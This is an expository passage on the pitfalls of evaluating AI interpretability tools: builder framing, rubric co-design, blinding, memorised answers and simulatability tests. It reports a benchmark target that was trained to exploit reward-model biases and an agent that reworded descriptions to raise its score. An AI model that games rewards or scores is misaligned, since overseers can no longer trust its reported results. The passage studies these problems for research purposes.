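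Changing the objective seems to reduce the problem. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewarded descriptions that helped remove the noise. In the earlier example, a noisy activation could have come from north or east, and a description that limits it to the east–west line shows that it came from east. Across the three models, 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% under the ordinary objective. Differences in how the models were run make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone.

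### Whether an influence changed the answer

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a post on a personal newsletter, Sood tested whether NLAs can explain why a model agreed with a user, rather than only describe what the user wrote and what the model answered. Sood asked two open models each question twice, once plainly and once with pressure, such as a user's stated preference or a report that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a run as swayed if the answer changed in the direction of the pressure. The NLA described the activation at the end of the pressured prompt, and Sood used a classifier to infer what had happened from only the words and word pairs in that description.

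On opinion-survey questions, the classifier used the description to identify the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the pressure with at least 0.81. But it was worse at identifying whether the pressure had swayed the model, scoring 0.601 for a stated preference and 0.577 for a report of majority opinion. The model's answer alone predicted whether it had been swayed about as well. A probe on the same activations scored 0.683 and 0.859, so at least for majority opinion, the activations contained information that the classifier did not extract from the description.

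On a separate set of questions about contested claims, the classifier scored between 0.829 and 0.920. Sood suspects this set was easier, since it contains only 32 distinct claims and the pressure worked in 47% of trials.

To test why the information was missing, Sood added a sentence to each description stating whether the model had been swayed. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, which fits the idea that training never rewarded the verbalizer for including this information. But Sood ran this test only on the easier questions, where the descriptions already distinguished swayed runs fairly well. The reconstructor may also have failed to use the sentence because its training data contained none like it. The finding needs replication because Sood worked alone, used Claude Code to implement and run the experiments, and lacked the hardware to test the largest released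 NLAs.

### Predicting through a few concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each token, the encoder calculates how strongly the target's activation expresses each of 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest. The decoder, a copy of the target with some trainable additions, receives only those concepts.

In the first stage, the target processes the first two parts of a web passage, and the decoder predicts the third from the concepts active in the second. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as marital status. The researchers therefore supply the passages, the number of concepts and, later, the questions and answers. A separate automated process labels the concepts only after training, using the texts that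 activate each one most strongly.

The first stage rewards concepts that help predict the actual next words in the passage. (Huang and colleagues also tried predicting the target's own output, with slightly worse results.) A concept can therefore be rewarded because it correlates with whatever drives the target's behaviour, even if the target doesn't use it.

In one example, the target's instructions state that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The concepts that Huang and colleagues list as relevant include ones labelled "Jeff" and "Luis", names that don't appear in the conversation. These concepts could help the decoder answer correctly that the target assumes a male user. But someone who took the labels literally would think the target was processing information about a man called Jeff. The "Jeff" concept may respond to men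 in general and have too narrow a label, or it may respond to the name and merely correlate with the assumption that the user is male. A correct answer about the user's gender doesn't distinguish these explanations.

The difference matters more when the decoder explains a decision. When the target refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, whereas the decoder cites legal liability. Liability concepts are active in these cases. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that liability influences the refusal, though they call such applications speculative. However, a request about explosives could activate a liability concept and separately cause a refusal, in which case the concept would predict the refusal without contributing to it. Researchers could test this by removing the concept from the target's activations and checking whether the target still refuses.

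### How much framing each objective admits

| Objective | Framing during training | Framing during use |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Questions, categories and answers | The question |
| Reconstruction | Summaries for the warm start, and a penalty for departing from it | A fixed prompt |
| Prediction | Questions and answers in the second stage | The question, and labels added to the concepts |

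Written answers give the builder the most influence, but they also let her penalise a verbalizer's false statements directly when she knows the correct answer, as she does when an oracle has to reproduce the text around an activation. Reconstruction does not penalise false statements directly. Its advantage is that a trained NLA describes an activation without a question from which it could guess the expected answer.

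The encoder learns its concepts through prediction, without using the builder's words. It also never receives the question, so its concepts can't be tailored to the question, and a reader can inspect the concepts behind an answer. But the decoder does receive the question, and its second stage of training is a form of matching written answers. The narrow channel did not reduce accuracy much on questions about users' gender and age, which Huang and colleagues had left out of training. With enough text in the first stage, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA model that had access to the whole activation.

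None of the three kinds of training is best in every respect. The number of places where framing can enter doesn't show how much of it reaches the output. Zhang and Turner's experiment measures this for reconstruction. A fair comparison would introduce the same bias into all three kinds of training, for example by adding a love of Carthage to LatentQA's written answers, and measure how much of it reached the output.

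### Criteria written while the system is being built

The builder also needs criteria for judging the finished system, and often writes them while still changing it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) document this in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. One of them spent 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Like the builder of an interpreter, the team had to decide what counted as a good output.

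The team wanted expert conversations to train the chatbot and as a standard for evaluating it. Eighteen teaching experts produced more than 130 dialogues with a simulated lecturer. These were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The training data therefore imitated the dialogues that the team also considered useful for evaluation.

The developers drafted the grading criteria from online guidance and invited experts to three workshops to improve them. The experts edited the draft, then compared some of the chatbot's outputs with scores from a language model that applied the criteria. Where they disagreed with the scores, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales or added guidance. They could not rerun the scoring to check the effect of an edit, and most of their changes were minor. The developers later asked experts to grade whole conversations,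 but the work proved too tedious, and the developers took over much of it.

These were reasonable responses to limited time and money. People often discover what they care about only when they read an output that lacks it. Szymanski and colleagues do not report that the process inflated the chatbot's scores, but the developers ended up building the chatbot, drafting the criteria and doing some of the grading.

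Automated grading also makes errors. Sood planted a unique word in every description from a swayed run, then gave a language model pairs of descriptions, one from a swayed run and one from an unswayed run. The model chose the right description 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, while guessing would give 50%. If a judge can miss a planted word, its failure to find a subtler signal doesn't show that the signal is absent.

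### Rubrics revised after reading outputs

A rubric, or written set of grading criteria, can't serve as an independent test of outputs that its writer used to revise it. One reason is that a draft can fit those outputs by chance. Suppose each draft grades nine reports in ten correctly. A single draft then has about a 10% chance of grading all 22 reports in a sample correctly. If the writer tries ten drafts whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one grades all 22 correctly is about 65%. She would then stop with a rubric that looks perfect but still misgrades one new report in ten. Real drafts resemble one another, so the exact figure would differ.

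Testing the final rubric on new reports would reveal those errors, but it would not remove a preference the builder acquired from the old ones. Suppose she reads several interpretations of the lake simulation, likes a passage about a norm of restraint, and adds a criterion that rewards identifying the agents' norms. The same interpreter's next interpretations will probably mention norms too, and will score well even if the agents take 10 fish only out of habit.

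Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revised a rubric in this way for their auditing benchmark. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The target's training texts included a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 such biases. An AI agent investigated the target and succeeded if its report established that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

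The researchers started from an earlier study's rubric, which they thought gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, and added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automated grader, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their judgements. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run, so they could not adjust it in response to the final results.

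The new clause rewards the kind of evidence that an NLA provides, so it may have contributed to the difference. The clause may also have been a fair correction, since a report that identifies the cause from activations has still identified it. Agents with sparse autoencoders could have benefited from the same clause, but those tools did not reliably raise their success rate. The researchers could settle this by grading every report under both the old and new rubrics, and by having a new sample graded by people who did not know which tools each agent had used.

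## Builders' expectations and answers the interpreter already knows

A *builder expectation* is what the builder, before running the interpreter, believes it will find. This expectation can affect her conclusion in three ways. She may hint at it in the prompt, as the builder at the lake did in prompts A and B. She may practice *selective acceptance*, keeping the outputs that agree with her and discarding or rerunning the rest. Or somebody may already have published the expected answer, so the interpreter can recall or guess it without using the data. Removing every hint from the prompt does not prevent the last two.

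### Rats labelled bright and dull

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, studied the same problem in human researchers by testing whether experimenters tend to obtain the results they expect. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats had been bred for skill in mazes, and the other six that theirs would be poor at it for genetic reasons. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, report that the supposedly bright rats did better from the start and that some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the starting position. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, gives a *p*-value of .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least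 this large in about one in 100 experiments.

The labels may have changed the rats as well as the scores, because students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more often and more gently. When Rosenthal revealed the deception after one of his two rat studies, students with "dull" rats still said that other people had been fooled but their own rat was "obviously really dull".

A reader's expectations can't change a finished log, so a closer comparison is an experiment in which expectations could affect only the scoring. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes 157 veterinary students scoring the behaviour of pigs in two videos, one of which supposedly showed pigs bred to be sociable. Both videos contained the same footage, mirrored and slightly changed in brightness so that the students would not recognise it. The students recorded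 more friendly interactions and fewer hostile ones when they thought they were watching the sociable pigs.

The usual remedy is *blinding*, which means that the people who run, measure or analyse an experiment are not given information that could influence the result. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes an experimenter who measured nerve terminals in healthy mice and in mice with a mutation used to model the disease ALS. The experimenter found no significant difference while blinded, but found a reduction of about 20% in the mutants after learning which mice were which. Only one experimenter was tested, and the two sets of measurements did not cover exactly the same cells.

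*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar studies in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. Effects were about 27% larger on average in the studies without blinding, though the two kinds of study may have differed in other ways. Expectations don't always have a measurable effect. Rosenthal himself cites a master's thesis that found none, and some later attempts to replicate his work with human subjects failed.

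### Keeping the outputs that agree

Suppose the builder at the lake has 100 logs, half from stable runs and half from collapsing ones, and expects cooperation in all of them. Her prompt gives no hint of this expectation. A new interpreter reports cooperation in 60% of stable runs and 20% of collapsing ones. Whenever it reports no cooperation, she assumes it misread the log and runs it again, stopping at the first report of cooperation or after five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that she gets a report of cooperation is 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) for a stable run and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) for a collapsing one.

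| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable runs reported as cooperative | 60% | 99% |
| Collapsing runs reported as cooperative | 20% | 67% |
| Replies that agree with the builder | 40% | 83% |
| Replies that are correct | 70% | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report of cooperation | 3.0 | 1.5 |

If she counts agreement as success, her reported success rate doubles while the interpreter's accuracy falls. She could reach 100% by also dropping the 17 or so logs on which it never agreed, perhaps calling them failed runs. She could do all this without being dishonest, because language models do misread logs and she has a reason to rerun each one. Her mistake is looking for errors only in the replies she dislikes.

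Readers could recover much of the lost information if the builder reported the number of attempts. When the interpreter first reports cooperation on attempt *k*, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 0.5^(*k*−1), which gives 3 on the first attempt, 1.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third. A first report of cooperation on the third attempt is therefore slight evidence of a collapse, but a builder who published it without mentioning the earlier attempts would be presenting it as support for cooperation.

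Holman and colleagues describe two similar practices in laboratories: stopping data collection as soon as the result is significant, and excluding inconvenient outliers. Blinding hinders both, because a researcher can't favour one group without knowing which samples belong to it.

### An agent compared with published experts

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied an interpreter whose expected answers had already been published. It analyzed circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Most of the components in these circuits were *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. In one task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

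Experts had already published the roles of the components in six such analyses, covering five tasks in four language models. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work the roles out again. For each component, it received 20 example prompts and some initial results, then worked in rounds. It analysed the latest results, stated several hypotheses and requested new experiments. It could ask for:

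- the *attention pattern*, which shows which earlier tokens a head draws on;
- the *logit lens*, which translates a component's output into the words it favours;
- *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and records how the network's prediction changes.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds before it described a component. Claude then grouped the components by the functions it had described. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each description to one of the published ones. Haklay and colleagues also scored how closely the groups matched the experts' groups, a comparison that needed no judge.

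By these measures the agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it usually did not match them perfectly. A one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single pass, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues see a flaw in the evaluation, because comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts. That criticism is fair, but the extra experiments may also have added little to the fixed results, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

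Some agreement would also arise by chance. The experts had divided each circuit into two to seven groups, so a judge that matched descriptions at random would be right half the time on the task with two groups and a third of the time on the two tasks with three. A score on those tasks is impressive only if it is well above these levels.

### When the expert label is doubtful

An agent that disagrees with an expert can still be right. Earlier researchers had labelled attention head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, a small model, a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

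As a general description of what the head does, the label is wrong more often than it is right. It does have some basis, since a head that chose at random among dozens of tokens would pick the previous one far less often. The head may also behave more regularly on the task for which the experts labelled it. The agent and the one-shot version likewise found several heads in another circuit that did not consistently fit the published description of them as fetching the value associated with an object.

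When a published label is doubtful, an agent that remembers it has an advantage over one that relies on observation. For example, an agent that accurately described head 2.6 as attending to the previous token in some contexts and elsewhere in others might not match the published label, but an agent that ignored its experiments and repeated the label from memory would.

The prompt may also have encouraged overly simple descriptions. The agent had to design experiments that could falsify its hypotheses, but it also had to give a final "unified hypothesis" covering most of the prompts. The prompt's writers assumed that each component has a main role, though they didn't hint at any particular one.

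### Recalled answers and informed guesses

Haklay and colleagues tested what Claude already knew by asking it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number, with their published roles. For example, it placed head 9.9 among the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so both the interpreter and the judge had probably seen the answer in training.

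The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this. Claude never stated during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, though the one-shot version described head 9.9 as following a "name mover" pattern. Some of its answers were also wrong, even though it could recite the correct ones when asked. A researcher who looked for copied phrases or a perfect score would probably have missed the problem.

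Claude did not recite the other circuits in the same way, but it could still make good guesses. On a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, it proposed, without running an experiment, a high-level algorithm similar to the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a small set of well-established behaviours in circuits, which leaves few plausible answers. The agent can therefore know roughly what experts would expect even if it has never seen the particular paper.

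A correct guess isn't necessarily a fault, since human researchers also start from what they learned from earlier circuits. But it isn't evidence that Claude can analyse a circuit nobody has explained.

### Mixing noise into the evidence

Being able to recite an answer doesn't establish that the agent relied on it. To test this, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the agent and the one-shot version received on the IOI task. They made a copy of each result with its values randomly permuted, so that a head's attention weights, for instance, might land on the wrong tokens. They then supplied the mixture

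(1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result.

At α = 0 the interpreter receives the true results, and at α = 1 it receives only permuted ones. Haklay and colleagues tested α = 0 and six values from 0.5 to 1, three times each. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially for both versions.

In the flat part, Claude may have relied on memory, which the noise does not affect, or it may have recovered the true pattern from the mixture. As an invented example of the second possibility, suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the correct name and 1% to each of ten other tokens. At α = 0.7, a typical mixed result gives the correct name about 28% and some random token 63%, so a single result is misleading. But if the researchers permute every result afresh, the random token changes from prompt to prompt. Averaged over many prompts, the correct name receives about 33%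 and each other token about 7%. At α = 0.9 the averages are 17% and 8%, and at α = 1 they are equal. An interpreter that compared results across prompts could therefore do well until the noise was heavy.

The fall above 0.7 is evidence that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. The head's number, the example sentences and the instructions were the same at every noise level, so if Claude had only been recalling the head's published role, it would have scored as well with permuted results as with true ones.

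The fall in score does not rule out memory's influence. Claude may have recalled a role and abandoned it when the results seemed to contradict it, or used its memory to choose between two readings of ambiguous results. Permuted results are also misleading, so the score at α = 1 may be lower than Claude could have reached with no results. A withheld-data baseline, in which the same agent describes each head without any tools or initial results, would measure that no-results score directly. The noise test also covers only one circuit, the one Claude demonstrably knew.

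### Grading by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way of grading the agent's groups that does not use the published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the network. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers take two heads and replace one set of weights in one head with the corresponding set from the other, then do the same for the other set separately. Each time, they measure how much the network's predictions for the next token change. The distance between the heads is

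½ (√*J*₁ + √*J*₂),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the changes caused by exchanging the first and second set of weights. Both are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and are zero when the swap leaves the predictions unchanged.

A *silhouette score* then measures how well the groups fit these distances. For each head, *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. It is close to 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, around 0 if it is about equally close to two groups, and negative if it is closer to another group. Haklay and colleagues compared random groups, the experts' groups and Claude's groups. The table shows the average scores, based on 40 examples per task.

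| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests the measure detects something real. On average, the agent's groups also scored higher than random ones but usually lower than the experts', most clearly on the boxes task. On four of the five tasks, groups with higher silhouette scores also tended to match the experts' groups more closely (Kendall rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74), but on the Pythia circuit the two were almost unrelated.

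This method removes both the doubtful labels and the judge's memory from the grading. However, it grades only the groups, so Claude would get the same score if it sorted the heads correctly but gave every group a false description. A correct grouping recalled from a paper would also score as well as one worked out from experiments. And swapping two heads may leave the predictions unchanged because neither head has much influence on them, not because the two do the same job. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved.

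They also suggest using it to choose among runs, which vary a lot. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score, while its average was −0.02. Choosing the best run is a form of selection, but the choice depends on the network's behaviour rather than the builder's expectation. She should still report the average and the number of runs, and test the chosen grouping on new examples, as with a revised rubric.

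### Whom to blind, and to what

In animal research, the ARRIVE guidelines' *Essential 10* separates blinding into four stages: assigning animals to groups, running the experiment, assessing the outcome and analysing the data. Someone can be blind at one stage and not at another. Similarly, the interpreter, the builder and the grader can be blinded separately, and blinding each would remove a different influence.

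A researcher can remove hints by leaving the builder's expectation out of the prompt, but she can't remove what the model learned in training. She can only make the published answer harder to recall. The agent's prompt identified each component by its layer and head number, so she could assign arbitrary numbers and have the tools translate them. Claude could then no longer match head 9.9 to a remembered list. But it would still need the example sentences to design experiments, and they would probably reveal the task. She could estimate how much Claude could still guess by applying Schulz and Scheuber's forecasting control to the descriptions. Researchers can avoid published answers altogether by testing agents on circuits whose ground truth they control.

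To prevent selective acceptance, the builder has to fix the prompt, the number of attempts and the rules for discarding an output before she reads any replies. The ARRIVE guidelines similarly recommend deciding beforehand how to handle outliers and missing data. Hiding which log produced which output would not be enough, because she could still pick out every reply that contains the word "cooperation". Deciding these things in advance would have prevented her from rerunning only the logs whose outputs disappointed her, but it would not remove hints she had already written into the prompt.

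A judge who doesn't know what the builder expects, or which interpreter wrote a description, can't favour the expected result or the preferred tool. Allen and Peterson took this precaution in the hospital experiment. In a circuit study, the judge has to see the published descriptions to compare the agent's with them. But the builder could mix in descriptions that Claude wrote without any experimental results, and not tell the judge which were which. If the judge matched both kinds to the published descriptions equally often, the agent's score would not be evidence that it had learned anything from its experiments. Even a blind judge, though, would mark down an accurate description of head 2.6 if it did not match the published label.

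## Testing interpretations against held-out criteria

Blinding a judge doesn't help if the question she is asked already contains the builder's view. A *held-out criterion* is a test that neither the interpreter nor the person who tuned it used while producing the interpretation. It differs from *held-out data*, which are new examples that the builder scores by the same question as before.

Suppose the builder of the lake simulation tunes her prompt on 20 logs of stable runs until the interpreter's replies attribute the agents' restraint to the restraint of others. She then tries the prompt on 20 new stable logs and counts the replies that mention restraint. These logs are held-out data, but an interpreter that mentions restraint for every stable log would pass this test, even if the agents take 10 fish from habit.

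For a held-out criterion, she needs a question that played no part in the tuning. She might ask how many fish the group will take in round 4 if she makes one agent take 12 in round 3. If the agents hold back only while the others do, all twenty will switch to 12 each and take 240 in total. If they hold back out of habit, they will take 200. She runs the simulation with that change and adds up the round 4 catches.

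Some interpretations don't imply either number. "The agents have settled on a norm of restraint" is compatible with 200 or 240, depending on whether the norm includes retaliation. The builder should ask for a more definite statement before the run, because afterwards she could read the right number into a vague statement.

### Descriptions checked on the examples that suggested them

Sparse autoencoders show what can go wrong when the question stays the same. Each of their coordinates, called a *feature*, responds to some pattern, and there are too many features for people to label by hand. Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI, prompts a language model to describe the pattern in texts that activate a feature. It then scores the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the sentences or tokens that activate the feature.

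In a 2026 audit of Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from a small Gemma model, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. The other seven described the input, although the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's next word.

Parkhamchuk and Payne partly blame Delphi's reliance on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Those examples often suggest a clean pattern, but weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier. A description based on the strongest examples can therefore fit all of them and still be wrong about most of what activates the feature.

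Adding examples would not fix the seven descriptions that missed an effect on the output. For feature 11, a human expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That description scored 55% on picking out sentences that activate the feature, while Delphi's description of input patterns scored 85.5%. The score measures only how well a description predicts which texts activate the feature, so identifying the feature's effect on the output does not in itself raise it.

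Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could test its hypotheses and amplify a feature to see what changed. Over 27 features it averaged 81.6%, against 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts. As they revised its instructions, the agent's descriptions became more like Delphi's, because that style scored well. In one run it tried 45 rewordings, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature further. By then the agent was writing descriptions to raise the score, so the score was no longer an independent test of them.

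The auditors argue that the scoring penalises careful descriptions, which is plausible for feature 11. But they also set the quality standards that Delphi's descriptions failed, and the experts wrote their descriptions to meet those standards, so the audit has its own co-design problem. A fairer test would measure whether each kind of description helps someone predict what the model writes when a researcher amplifies the feature.

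### Predicting behaviour under changed conditions

An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps someone predict what the system will do under changed conditions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation was a poor guide to how the model answers questions.

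Chen and colleagues define two measures. Let *C* be a set of changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer. For a question *x* in *C*, let *h*(*x*) be the answer that a reader infers and *o*(*x*) the answer that the model gives. Then

precision = the share of questions in *C* for which *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*),

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*.

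Generality is needed because an explanation could achieve perfect precision by applying only to near-copies of the original question.

"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. On yes-or-no questions, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, matched these predictions about 80% of the time. This match rate, called precision, did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. For example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Muslims rarely eat pork, then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. A plausible explanation may therefore still mislead readers about the model.

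A precision of 80% doesn't establish that the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed the same answers without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, therefore have the predictor answer twice. It first answers from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, which gives a withheld-data baseline with the explanation as the withheld data. It then answers again with the explanation added. The gain in accuracy, or *uplift*, measures the explanation's contribution.

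*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early automated version of this comparison that uses yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics. GPT-4 received examples of a model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted the model's probability of answering "yes" to new questions. Some of the new questions contained details that appeared in none of the examples, so GPT-4 could not rely on copying the nearest example. Without explanations, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual answers was 0.10 for one of the two models tested and 0.08 for the other. None of four kinds of explanation changed either figure by more than 0.02, and Mills and colleagues concluded that none beat the no-explanation control on average. GPT-4 did predict better in a separate check with explanations known to be true, so it could use a good explanation. The benchmark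 is now mainly of historical interest because both tested models were small and are old.

### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A predictor that already knows the task may gain little from an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a profession to a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct profession would therefore score 0.5. Yet predictors given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have anticipated some of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it.

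Explanations added little to this. One method associated the class "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another produced a list about professors and scholarship that counted against the class. Both methods scored 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

An earlier protocol replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to stop predictors from relying on their own knowledge. Poché and colleagues tested the protocol with an empty explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". This explanation contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method because it revealed which label stood for which profession. Predictors could therefore meet a criterion meant to test their understanding of the classifier just by decoding the labels.

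These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing several predictors, including an explanation that only leaks the labels among the explanations tested, and using tasks that a predictor can't easily solve from general knowledge.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpreters on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds unexpected behaviour and measures what changes it:

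1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. An investigator, usually the same model, runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applies the fixed question to every answer.
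4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 answers. The investigator concluded that the original names had misled Gemma.

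Karvonen and colleagues find many of these explanations compelling but expect some to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured outcomes instead of treating the explanations as true. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard cases in between. The false claims are not obviously false, because they come from hypotheses the investigator considered worth testing.

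In the main evaluation, a predictor received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims for three models acting as the predictor.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
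|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and the number of tokens the tools could read. With Opus 4.8, the differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. These differences come from a separate analysis and don't exactly match the table. The experiment could have missed a gain of about 0.01, but it showed no sign of a large one. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

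### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. When the description didn't mention a cause, the predictor seems to have treated that as evidence against the cause, which is the mistake Šekrst and Geld feared regulators would make.

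The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, a language-model judge found only three for which the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause. Vaguer hints were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed the AUROC by only 0.001. The predictor could apparently get most of the same information from the transcript.

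In one example from an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had chosen "xqc" because the channel is well known. The predictor then wrongly lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations represented but misleading about why Gemma chose that channel.

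This also helps explain why the same kinds of tool had succeeded on models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The secret appears nowhere in the prompt, so a researcher can look in the tool's output for concepts that the prompt doesn't account for. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many other things that the activations also represent.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on the predictor that receives it, so a simulatability score measures the two together. Gemini's score fell sharply with the NLA, while the scores of Opus and GPT-5.5 barely changed. In a related experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour using CHIVE's investigations. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which hurt strong predictors.

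### What the result covers

CHIVE can test only behaviour that a researcher can change by editing the prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need an interpreter to predict the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues use CHIVE as a proxy for cases that nobody can check directly. They also don't know how well any tool could have done, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. They left out tools that change activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment.

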